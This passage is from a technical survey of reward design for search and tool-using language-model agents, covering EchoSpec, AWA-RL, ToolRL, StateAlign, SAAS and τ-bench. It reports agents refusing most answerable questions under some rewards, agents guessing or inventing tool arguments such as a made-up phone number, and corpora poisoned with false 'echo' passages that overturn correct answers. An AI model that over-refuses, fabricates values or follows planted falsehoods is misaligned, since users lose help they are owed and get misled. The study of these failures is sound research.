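The agents tended to follow the echoes whether they were true or false. When the echoes asserted the true answer in otherwise identical wording, accuracy rose from 17–26% to 48–57%. Search-R1 made about 2.5 searches per question on the original corpus and 1.9 with eight echoes, true or false. It seems to have stopped searching once a passage stated an answer, since an exact-match reward on a clean corpus gives it little reason to continue.

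### Stopping before the evidence

To find where the agents went wrong, Yang and colleagues took the questions each agent had answered correctly on the original corpus and separated the rollouts that retrieved the primary passage from those that didn't. All three agents in the table are versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Agent | Echoes | Retrieved the primary passage | Switched after retrieving it | Switched without it |
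|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search training | 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| No search training | 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Exact-match reward | 1 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% |
| Exact-match reward | 8 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 1 | 65.4% | 31.2% | 66.3% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 8 | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

Agents that had the primary passage resisted eight echoes about as well as one. But eight echoes filled the top search results, and far fewer rollouts reached that passage. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents fail because they stop searching early, and that they can weigh the evidence well enough once they have it.

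The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the rollouts that found the passage may have been on easier questions. A further experiment suggests stopping early is only part of the problem. When the harness forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, it found the primary passage for 29.5% of all questions instead of 14.0%, but it still changed 55.5% of its previously correct answers, down from 64.4%. Many of the extra searches were for confirmation of the false answer. When asked who wrote a song called "The Story", Search-R1 read echoes naming Tim Hanseroth and then searched for "Tim Hanseroth". The right answer was Tim's twin brother, Phil. Yang and colleagues also report that the agents they forced to keep searching sometimes gave the echoes' answer even after retrieving the primary passage.

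### Why abstention disappears

In another test, Yang and colleagues removed the primary passage and any related passage that revealed the answer, and told the agent it could abstain. The 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 47% of these questions before training. Within 100 steps of training on exact match, the rate fell to between 3 and 14%, depending on the random seed.

The original 47% overstates how well the untrained model recognized missing evidence. Every model in this test abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so the untrained model also declined many questions whose answers it could have looked up. Training reduced a general tendency to abstain more than it reduced an ability to notice missing evidence.

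*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop with a different agent. The untrained model answered "I don't know" to 18.75% of questions, and a version trained to give correct answers did so for 3.65%. Accuracy rose from 41% to 51%. The test had only 80 questions, so the drop amounts to about a dozen answers.

The exact-match reward explains the change. It scores an abstention 0, the same as a wrong answer, so even a 2% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that if a grader gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Searching doesn't change this, because the agent still gains by guessing when the search fails. Such a grader also gives no credit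 for asking what the user meant.

Kalai and colleagues wrote mainly about benchmarks, and nine of the ten they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

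### The price of a wrong answer

The obvious repair is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the agent has a chance p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p)λ = p(1 + λ) − λ.

This is greater than 0, the value of abstaining, when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

| λ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Value of answering with a 40% chance |
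|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 |

When λ = 0, as in exact-match scoring, the threshold is zero. A designer can get the same thresholds by scoring wrong answers 0 and rewarding abstentions. Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of λ is equivalent to an abstention reward of λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 3 for an error has the same effect as a reward of 0.75 for "I don't know".

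Yang and colleagues set λ at only 0.1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the agent has more than a 9% chance of being right. Two other features of their reward discourage guessing. First, a right answer earns 1 only if the agent has retrieved the primary passage, and 0.25 otherwise, which raises the threshold without that passage to 0.1/0.35, or 29%. Second, abstaining earns 1 when the evidence has been deleted, though the agent can't be sure whether it has. If the agent has seen only echoes and there is a 10% chance that the primary passage is gone, abstaining has an expected reward of 0.1, and the threshold rises to 0.2/0.35, or 57%.

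### How GRPO cancels the penalty

GRPO undoes much of this. As the flight example showed, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap when a group has only two different scores. When no rollout is right, the only scores are 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, so λ cancels. Suppose two of five rollouts abstain and three give wrong answers. With λ = 1, the mean is −0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each abstention has an advantage of 0.6/0.49 = +1.22 and each wrong answer −0.4/0.49 = −0.82.

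With λ = 0.1, the mean is −0.06 and the standard deviation 0.049, so the advantages are the same. In general, if k of G rollouts abstain and the rest are wrong, the advantages are +√((G − k)/k) and −√(k/(G − k)).

If one rollout in the group is right, the size of λ matters again, but the standard deviation is much larger. It is 0.42 for a group with one right answer, two abstentions and two wrong answers at λ = 0.1. GRPO therefore magnifies reward differences more than eight times as much in the group where every answer was wrong. Even if a designer chooses a small λ to discourage only the wildest guesses, training strongly pushes the agent towards abstaining on every hard question. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent with standard GRPO at λ = 0.1, it was abstaining on 61 to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

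They subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the five-rollout example, the advantages are then +0.06 and −0.04 for λ = 0.1, and +0.6 and −0.4 for λ = 1. In runs with this change, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 steadily raised abstention when the evidence had been deleted from 31.3% to 44.9%, while accuracy on the unaltered corpus fell from 24.7% to 20.9%. Abstention was already above 30% at λ = 0 because the reward for abstaining correctly applied even without a penalty.

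### Training on altered corpora

Because a penalty alone can't teach an agent to look past the echoes, EchoSpec trains it on questions for which the researchers have altered the corpus in one of five ways. Each alteration has a known correct response.

| Change to the corpus | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary passage | The original answer |
| Add echoes of a false claim | The original answer |
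| Add echoes of the true claim | The original answer |
| Edit the primary passage to state a different answer | The new answer |
| Delete the evidence | Abstain |

The true and false echoes have the same wording except for the answer, so an agent can't learn to recognise the false ones by their style and has to find the primary passage. Under the fourth change, that passage determines the correct answer even when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

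Untrained agents rarely search past the first echoes, which leaves reinforcement learning little to build on. So training begins with a warm start, in which the agent imitates successful searches. A model with 32 billion parameters produces these with the help of a note listing the articles that lead to the answer. Yang and colleagues keep a rollout only if it passes three checks:

- It reaches the right answer with the primary passage retrieved, or abstains on deleted evidence after at least three searches.
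- Before it searches for an article on the list, that article's title has appeared in the question or in an earlier result.
- It never mentions the note.

They then delete the note and fine-tune the smaller model on about 3,600 of these rollouts.

The reinforcement learning stage adds a bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the primary passage and up to 0.15 for the articles leading to it. The agent gets the bonus whether it answers or abstains, so the bonus doesn't change the threshold for answering. During training and testing, the search engine also hides passages the agent has already seen, so a new query can't return the same echoes.

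### What improved and what did not

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of figures are for eight false echoes. The second of these columns covers all questions, including those the agent could not answer before.

| Training | Correct answers overturned | Primary passage found | Accuracy | Abstained when evidence was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
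| Exact-match reward | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Reward with λ, no warm start | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Warm start only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

The penalty restored some abstention but did not reduce the echoes until the agent had also learned from the warm start. The bonus for reaching evidence made no clear difference after this warm start, and seemed to help only when the smaller model had produced its own, weaker examples.

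EchoSpec more than halved the share of correct answers overturned, and it did about as well on a second model family, Llama. Still, eight echoes overturned about 30% of correct answers, and the agent reached the primary passage in only about a quarter of cases. The 30% is an average over two sets of echoes. The agent switched away from 19.0% of its correct answers when the echoes came from the language model that had written the training echoes, and from 38.8% when they came from a different model. Most of this gap arose when the agent failed to find the primary passage, so it may have partly learned to distrust one model's phrasing.

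That distrust lowers accuracy when the echoes are true. With eight true echoes, the EchoSpec agent was right about 44% of the time, compared with 56% for Search-R1. TrustRAG, an existing filter that removes clusters of similar passages from the search results, cut the overturned share to 22.8% without any training, but its accuracy with eight false echoes was only 9.4%. Combining it with EchoSpec lowered the overturned share to 12.8% and raised that accuracy to 19.0%.

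### Setting the reward by what the model can already answer

EchoSpec needs questions with a known primary passage and a corpus the researchers can edit. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, proposed a method in July 2026 that needs neither. Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or AWA-RL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a reward for abstaining that differs from question to question. Before this training, an earlier version of the agent attempts each question to give an estimate p of its chance of success. The starting reward for abstaining is

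1 − p^γ,

where γ, which Zhang and colleagues call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and any p below 0.05 counts as 0.05. Suppose p is 0.3. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.7 and an attempt is worth about 0.3, so the agent should abstain. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.21, so it should try. The break-even chance falls from 50% to about 25%. A second rule lowers the reward if the agent abstains more often than the estimates predict, and raises it if the agent abstains less.

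AWA-RL with γ = 0.2, applied to a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's searches, raised precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) from 0.559 to 0.662. The agent abstained on 19.2% of questions, and its accuracy over all questions fell from 0.552 to 0.529. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 gave slightly lower precision (0.649) and clearly lower accuracy (0.488).

The reward for abstaining depends on how hard the question was for an earlier version of the agent, not on what the current search has found. A rollout that has just retrieved the decisive passage therefore gets as much for abstaining as one on the same question that has found nothing. This may matter when the evidence for an easy question is missing. In Yang and colleagues' deleted-evidence test, the AWA-RL agent almost never abstained. The test was harsh because it allowed only four searches, whereas Zhang and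 colleagues had trained the agent with up to 20 turns. In one half of the test, about 60% of rollouts ended with a request for a fifth search. But doubling the limit raised abstention only to about 0.5%. The agent also declined hardly any ordinary questions, which is hard to reconcile with the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues report.

### Agents that refuse too much

Abstaining requires no searching and never incurs the penalty for a wrong answer, so an agent may learn to abstain before it learns to find answers.

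When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent without first fine-tuning it on good searches, a fixed abstention reward of just 0.05 led it to decline 99.9% of questions and get none right. As written, that reward favours abstaining only when the chance of success is below 5%. The cause is probably normalisation, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They standardise rewards within each group, so in a group with no right answers, an abstention reward of 0.05 has the same effect as one of 0.9. Unanswerable questions in the training data also led to frequent abstention. When they made up 30% of the data, the agent abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 0.472 to 0.305.

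EchoSpec avoids such a collapse but still often declines to answer. With the evidence intact, the 7-billion-parameter agent abstained on 27.8% of questions, only ten percentage points less than when the evidence was missing. The Llama version distinguished the two cases better, abstaining on 25.0% of questions with the evidence intact and 52.5% with it missing. On seven standard question sets with no added echoes, the 7-billion-parameter agent had higher precision than Search-R1 (47.1% against 38.4%) but answered fewer questions correctly overall (34.9% against 38.4%). Search-R1 correctly answered 22% of the questions that the EchoSpec agent declined.

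Liu and colleagues tried giving a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" only when every rollout in the group had failed. Even so, a 3-billion-parameter agent trained this way said it 35.2% of the time, and its accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 45.1% for an agent trained on correctness alone. Accuracy recovered to 44.8% when they largely withheld the reward until the agent's progress on answering had levelled off, and never gave it on questions where the rollouts still produced many different answers. The agent then said "I don't know" to 16.8% of questions. The correctness-trained agent failed about three quarters of those questions in all five attempts.

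## StateAlign and ToolRL: rewarding the tool call or only its result

The search agents covered so far had a single tool that took a single input, so almost any query was a valid call. Agents that change bookings or control devices choose among many tools, and each tool needs exact inputs. A call has three parts: the tool's name, the names of its arguments, and a value for each argument. If the airline customer wants the Friday evening flight, the right call might be

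change_flight(booking = "QX41", date = "11 December", flight = "AL208").

It can go wrong in several ways:

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent calls cancel_booking | The customer loses the seat |
| Invented tool | It calls move_passenger, which doesn't exist | The harness returns an error |
| Missing argument | It leaves out the flight number | The tool returns an error |
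| Wrong or invented value | It enters AL202, the morning flight | The customer is on the wrong flight |
| Needless call | It looks up a booking it has already read | The customer waits longer |

These are usually mistakes, although the section on Composer describes calls that an agent learned to break deliberately.

### ToolRL's step reward

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained models on 4,000 examples. Each example is one step of a conversation, with a reference for what the agent should do next. The reward adds up three kinds of agreement between the agent's calls and the reference calls:

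- **Tool names:** the number of names that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either.
- **Argument names:** the same ratio for the arguments of each reference call, added up over the calls.
- **Argument values:** one point for each value that is exactly right.

If R is this sum and S is the highest sum possible, the correctness score is

6 · R/S − 3,

which lies between −3 and 3. S is 1, plus the number of reference calls, plus the number of their arguments. The agent gets one more point if its output has the required parts in the right order, so the whole reward runs from −3 to 4.

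The flight example has one reference call with three arguments, so S = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. An agent that enters the wrong flight number gets 1 for the tool, 1 for the argument names and 2 for the values. Its correctness score is 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8, and the format point brings the reward to 2.8.

| What the agent does | Tool | Argument names | Values | Correctness | With format point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
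| Makes the reference call | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Enters the wrong flight number | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Leaves out the flight number | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Calls an unrelated tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Asks the customer a question instead | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The alternative is an all-or-nothing reward, which *SpaceTools* (2025) used as a baseline. It gave 1 only if the tool's name and all its arguments exactly matched the reference. If every attempt in a GRPO group contains a different small error, they all receive no reward and the agent learns nothing from them, whereas ToolRL's reward can still rank them.

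When Qian and colleagues replaced their graded score with an all-or-nothing one, accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use, fell for all three models they tried. It fell from 46.2% to 36.7% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 44.1% to 36.0% for a Llama model with 3 billion, and only from 53.0% to 51.4% for a Qwen model with 3 billion. The smallest model still wrote simple calls almost as well as before, but when none of the available tools was relevant, it refrained from calling one only 12% of the time, down from 56%.

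### What a reference call leaves out

The graded score measures similarity to the reference, not harm. A wrong flight number scores 0.4 higher than a missing one, so an agent that has lost track of the number does better by making one up than by leaving it out. But a missing number only produces an error message, while a wrong one puts the customer on the wrong plane.

The reward also penalises valid alternatives. A careful agent might check that the evening flight has a free seat before changing the booking. If the reference goes straight to the change, this check gets a negative correctness score, even though the agent reaches the same result one step later.

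Finally, the agent practises one step at a time, on conversations in which someone else took all the earlier steps, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own calls. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with ToolRL's reward and found that the correctness score stopped rising after about 25 to 30 training steps. The models succeeded on only 2.3% and 4.6% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which require a series of calls over several user messages. This was barely more than before training. Larger models gain more. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by Qian and colleagues went from 4.3% to 18.1% on an earlier version of these tasks.

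### Rewarding only the result

An outcome reward accepts any sequence of calls that works, and the developer doesn't need a reference for every call. But it also discourages good steps in failed rollouts, as the flight example showed. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked for the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille. The agent sensibly searched for his father first and found the right man, but gave the father as its answer.

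Even so, an outcome reward can teach an agent to use a tool more. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, gave a model a calculator for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 99, 11, 46 and 48 make 44 as (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). The reward depended only on the final expression. During training, average calculator calls per rollout rose from below one to about one. After 100 steps, the model solved 56.6% of puzzles at the first attempt, up from 35.8%. A model trained the same way without a calculator reached 50.6%.

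Xu and Wang conclude that reinforcement learning encourages tool use where it helps. However, they did not test the model with a calculator that was no help, and the model had first imitated demonstrations that typically contained one call, so it may only have returned to that pattern. Jin and colleagues come close to the missing test, since their search agents stopped searching when the search engine returned random passages.

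The training algorithm mattered too. The figures above are for RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With GRPO, both the reward and the use of the calculator collapsed after about 30 steps. Xu and Wang blame noisy updates from groups in which nearly all attempts scored the same.

### A reward model for tool calls

Ma and colleagues keep the outcome reward and add a small reward for each call, without requiring a reference call. They had a large model, DeepSeek-R1, read complete rollouts and mark each call 0 or 1 for necessity (whether it made progress on the task) and 0 or 1 for quality (whether the agent used the tool correctly). The call's score is the product of the two marks, so a well-worded but pointless search gets 0. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 marked rollouts to predict these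 scores. Human annotators checked 100 rollouts and found about 89% of the marks correct.

Both marks turned out to be necessary. The table shows what happened when a 3-billion-parameter search agent learned from each version, using PPO.

| Reward added to the outcome reward | Average accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | not reported |
| Quality only | 31.1% | 3.96 |
| Necessity only | 32.3% | 2.82 |
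| Necessity × quality | 34.9% | 2.75 |

An agent rewarded for quality alone can collect more reward by making extra well-worded searches. The agent trained this way made almost four searches per question on every test set, including those where one is often enough, and it was less accurate than with no added reward.

GRPO had a different problem, because later calls build on earlier mistakes and so tend to score lower. Suppose first calls average 0.9 and third calls 0.5. If training compares all calls in the group with a common average of 0.7, a third call that scores 0.6 counts as below average even though it is better than the usual third call, and the agent learns to stop after one or two calls. Ma and colleagues therefore compared first calls only with other first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on, which raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%.

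The gains over using the outcome reward alone are consistent but small. On search questions, they range from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points across two model sizes and two algorithms. On tasks such as library management and travel planning, which use a variety of tools, an F1 score rose from 39.7 to 43.3.

### Higher scores and more invented tools

Rewarding an agent for the right call or the right result may teach it to act when it shouldn't. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) compares several agents built on Qwen3-8B. One of them, LoopTool, was trained on data that its developers repeatedly refined. Its accuracy on BFCL v4's multi-turn tasks was 53.1%, compared with 45.5% for the original model. But its rate of tool hallucination, which means acting as though it had a suitable tool when it had none, was also higher, at 64.3% compared with 59.8%. Another agent, AWM, was trained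 in artificial environments. Its accuracy was only about one point higher than the original model's, and its hallucination rate was 65.9%.

The original model often recognises that a value is missing and acts anyway. In one example, a user asks it to set up two-factor authentication but gives no phone number. The model decides in its reasoning to ask for the number, then calls the tool with "+1234567890". In a test of 300 such cases, the model identified the missing value in its reasoning 95% of the time but asked for it only 65% of the time. When nothing was missing, it chose the right tool in 97 to 98% of cases.

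The training data may partly explain this. In about 87% of the examples used for ToolRL and LoopTool, the right next step is to make the call, so an agent can do well without learning to check whether it has what it needs.

### Paired task states

StateAlign trains on about 30,000 examples made by editing recorded conversations so that they call for different actions. Lu and colleagues define five conditions, which would look like this in the flight example:

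| Condition | What the agent has | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | The booking number, the date and the flight | Change the booking |
| User must supply a value | A request that doesn't specify which Friday flight | Ask the customer |
| A tool can supply a value | The customer's name but no booking number | Look up the booking |
| Infeasible | No tool that changes bookings | Say that it can't make the change |
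| Finished | A message confirming the change | Reply without another call |

More than half of the examples come in pairs. One example in each pair is in the ready condition, and the other differs from it in a single respect that changes the right action. An agent that always calls the tool therefore fails on one example in every pair.

The agent then acts in short exchanges. If it asks the right question, it gets the recorded user's answer and continues. For tasks that end in a call, the reward is

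0.8^(k−1) · α · c,

where k is the step at which the agent makes the required call, α is 0.5 if it made extra calls and 1 otherwise, and c is 1 if it also handles the next step correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that asks which flight the customer wants and then books it gets 0.8. If it also looks up the baggage rules, it gets 0.4. If it guesses the flight before asking, the exchange ends with a reward of 0. Lu and colleagues call this an outcome reward, but it still compares the required calls with recorded ones, so it can penalise a valid alternative just as ToolRL's does.

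### Scoring the same words in two states

The outcome reward can't separate the sensible parts of a response from the rest. An agent might reason "the customer didn't say which flight", then "it's probably the morning one", and still end up asking. StateAlign therefore adds a score for each token the agent writes. A frozen copy of the original model calculates how probable the token is in the actual state, and how probable the same token would be in the paired state. In both cases, it also reads a description of the correct actions, which the agent itself never sees. The score is

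r = log P(token | actual state) − log P(token | paired state),

limited to the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose the customer hasn't chosen a flight in the actual state but has in the paired one. If a word in "which flight would you like?" has a probability of 0.30 in the actual state and 0.15 in the paired one, its score is log 2, or about +0.69. If the first token of a guessed flight number has a probability of 0.05 in the actual state and 0.40 in the paired one, the difference in log probability is −2.08, which the limit raises to −1. Training makes the question more likely and the guess less likely. A word that fits both states equally well scores about 0.

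These scores remain useful when GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Eight attempts at a task may all succeed and earn the same reward, even though some relied on unsupported assumptions. Lu and colleagues examined 50 such groups and found that average token scores differed between attempts in every group.

### What StateAlign improved

All the agents in the table start from Qwen3-8B. The last two columns show how often they hallucinated a tool.

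| Training | Multi-turn accuracy | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 45.5% | 59.8% | 28.2% |
| ToolRL, its own data | 48.9% | 58.7% | 31.1% |
| ToolRL's reward, StateAlign's data | 53.0% | 55.5% | 29.8% |
| All-or-nothing step reward, StateAlign's data | 51.9% | 55.6% | 26.6% |
| StateAlign's outcome reward only | 53.0% | 62.2% | 30.3% |
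| Complete StateAlign | 55.2% | 56.1% | 25.0% |

Much of the improvement comes from the data. Training with ToolRL's reward on the new examples raised accuracy by about four points and lowered both hallucination rates. With the outcome reward on the same examples, the agent invented tools more often than the original model did. Adding the token scores reversed this, but when no tool was available, the complete method did no better than either of the simpler step rewards. At this size, its advantage is in the other two columns.

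The token scores made a larger difference to models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, lowering the no-tool rate from 54.7% to 44.1% for the 4-billion model and from 56.9% to 45.0% for the 14-billion model. But the 14-billion model got slightly worse when given only an irrelevant tool, hallucinating in 22.6% of cases, up from 20.7% before training. Lu and colleagues report how much the multi-turn scores vary between repeated tests of the same trained model, but not between training runs, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

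The agent also acted more consistently on its own reasoning. Among responses that recognised a missing value, the share that correctly asked for it rose from 68.8% to 83.2%. When its reasoning proposed asking or taking another step first, the original model still made the call 17.4% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the StateAlign agent.

### When a tool returns an error

A correct call can still fail. In one BFCL task, the agent has to start a car, and the tool returns a message that the doors must be locked first. The original model reported the failure and asked whether to lock them. The StateAlign agent locked the doors and tried again. That attempt failed because the brake pedal also had to be pressed, so the agent pressed it and started the engine.

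In 11.6% of user turns that included a tool error, the original model didn't attempt another call right after the first error and failed the turn. StateAlign lowered this to 2.7%. On tasks where every agent had an error, the StateAlign agent succeeded in 81.5% of turns, compared with 74.6% for the original model and 79.3% for LoopTool. The token scores contributed little to recovery in the largest model, which succeeded in 79.8% of turns with an error when trained with them and 79.7% when trained with the outcome reward alone.

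The benchmark counts persistence as success, which is reasonable for locking car doors. But if the airline's tool replied that the customer must first pay a $90 change fee, asking the customer would be better than paying and trying again. These errors are also easy to notice because the tool reports them. If a tool returned a wrong departure time without warning, the agent would have to check another source to discover the error, as with EchoSpec's false passages.

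### Why a correct answer does not limit the number of calls

As the perfume example showed, an exact-match reward gives the agent no reason to skip a needless search. StateAlign discourages extra calls by halving the reward, but it needs a recorded conversation to identify them.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed a search agent rewarded only for correct answers. Searching helps with hard questions, but the agent began to search on easy ones too. By step 50, it searched on almost every question, including those it could answer from memory. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence.

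These searches take time and money and can also lower accuracy. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tracked questions that an agent answered correctly early in training with zero, one or two searches. Later in training, the agent used more searches on the same questions, and misleading search results turned some of its right answers into wrong ones.

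### The danger of a fixed price

To reduce calls, Tang and colleagues tried subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each one. The agent searched far less, its accuracy fell below that of the agent trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. The agent had learned to avoid searches it needed, much like the Searchers in the Search-R1 section.

GRPO's rescaling probably makes this more likely. Suppose five attempts at a hard question all fail, after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 searches, and each search lowers the reward by 0.1. The rewards are 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The attempt that guessed without searching has an advantage of +1.41, and the one that searched four times has −1.41. A penalty of 0.01 per search would give the same advantages. The agent therefore learns to search less on the questions where it most needs to search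 better.

A less drastic price can still hurt. OTC-PO, an earlier method, rewards an agent for getting more correct answers out of fewer calls. Chen and colleagues compared it with Search-R1 and with their own method, AKBE, on a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Method | Multi-hop: exact match | Multi-hop: searches | Single-hop: exact match | Single-hop: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.4% | 3.16 | 55.0% | 1.41 |
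| OTC-PO | 41.3% | 2.06 | 54.9% | 1.02 |
| AKBE | 46.8% | 2.60 | 55.9% | 1.16 |

On questions that need only one fact, OTC-PO reduced the number of searches with almost no loss of accuracy. On multi-hop questions, the agent made about a third fewer searches, and its accuracy fell by four points.

### Charging only for calls the model could do without

SAAS first finds out whether the agent needs to search. During training, the agent attempts each question several times with the search engine and several times without it. What happens next depends on the results:

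- If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search on that question carries a penalty.
- If none of them succeeds but an attempt with search does, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used.
- Otherwise, searching is free.

If the penalty is 0.1 per extra search, correct attempts that used two, three and five searches on a question that requires searching lose 0, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so searching less doesn't improve the reward for a failed attempt. Tang and colleagues also add the penalty only after the agent's scores stop improving, so that it learns to use the search engine before it learns to search less.

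| Method | 3B model: accuracy | 3B model: searches | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG, which rewards individual searches | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

On the smaller model, SAAS was the most accurate and searched the least. On the larger model, it was 1.1 points less accurate than HiPRAG but made fewer than half as many searches. Applying the penalty from the start lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 40.9%. Deciding which questions require a search only once, before training, lowered it to 42.8%, because the agent learns to answer more questions without searching as training goes on. The larger SAAS agent still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1.

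AKBE makes the same comparison but doesn't change the reward. It adds a second training objective, in which the agent imitates one of its own successful attempts. The agent imitates an attempt without search if one succeeded, and otherwise the successful attempt with the fewest searches. Compared with Search-R1, this reduced searches by 18% and raised average accuracy over seven test sets by 1.85 points. More than a third of the accuracy gain came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions.

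*ToolVision* (2026) uses similar paired attempts to encourage tool calls. It trains models to use image tools and gives a bonus for successful tool use only on questions where comparing the attempts shows that tools help.

Under all these methods, a lucky guess can count as knowledge. If an agent has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly and makes eight attempts without searching, at least one will be right 57% of the time, and at least two 19% of the time. AKBE requires only one success, so it sometimes trains the agent to repeat a lucky guess. SAAS requires two. When Tang and colleagues lowered the requirement to one, the smaller model searched slightly less and its accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.1%.

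## τ-bench: customer-service agents rewarded for the final state of a database

ToolRL and StateAlign compare an agent's calls with recorded ones, so they can penalise an agent that reaches the right result with different calls. In customer service, a program can often check the result directly by querying the database after the conversation ends to verify that the customer has the right booking.

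The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which the company Sierra launched in June 2024. The Greek letter τ (tau) stands for "tool-agent-user". *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes its 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Sierra intended the benchmark for testing agents, but other researchers have since used its tasks to train them.

### The policy, the tools and the customer

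The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which can change the database, and a written policy with rules such as these:

- The agent must describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it.
- It may not change the flights in a basic economy booking, the cheapest fare.
- It may cancel any booking within 24 hours of purchase. After that, it may cancel an economy or basic economy booking only if the airline has cancelled the flight or the customer's insurance covers the reason.
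- A customer may use only one travel certificate per booking.

The tools enforce only some of the rules. They reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but they will change a basic economy flight, which the rules forbid, if the agent calls the tool to do it. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, the success rate of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%.

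A language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that sets out the customer's identity, goal and acceptable compromises. The agent learns about this instruction only through what the customer says, and the customer never sees the agent's tool calls. The customer's wording varies between runs, so the same task leads to different conversations. Yao and colleagues read samples of failed airline conversations and attributed at most 4% of the failures to the simulated customer. Causing few failures doesn't make the simulated customer realistic, however, as the next section's comparison with 451 people shows.

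### A booking that succeeds

In one airline task, the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy and not before 11 a.m. She has three bags and would like to pay with her two travel certificates. Her instruction tells her not to volunteer anything. GPT-4o handled the task like this:

1. It asked for her user ID, then for the type of trip, the date, the cabin, the passengers and whether she wanted insurance. She answered, but didn't mention the 11 a.m. limit.
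2. It looked up her profile, which showed a gold membership, certificates worth $100 and $250, and two credit cards.
3. It found two direct flights, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. She turned both down as too early.
4. It searched for flights with one stop and offered two that left in the evening, for $255 and $261. She took the cheaper one.
5. It summarised the booking and asked how she wanted to pay. The policy allowed only one certificate, so they settled on the $250 one, with the remaining $5 on a particular card.
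6. She said yes, and it made the booking.

The expected database contains one new reservation with those two flights, three free bags, no insurance and that exact split of the payment. If the agent had charged the other card or made her pay for a bag, it would have scored 0.

The reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output.

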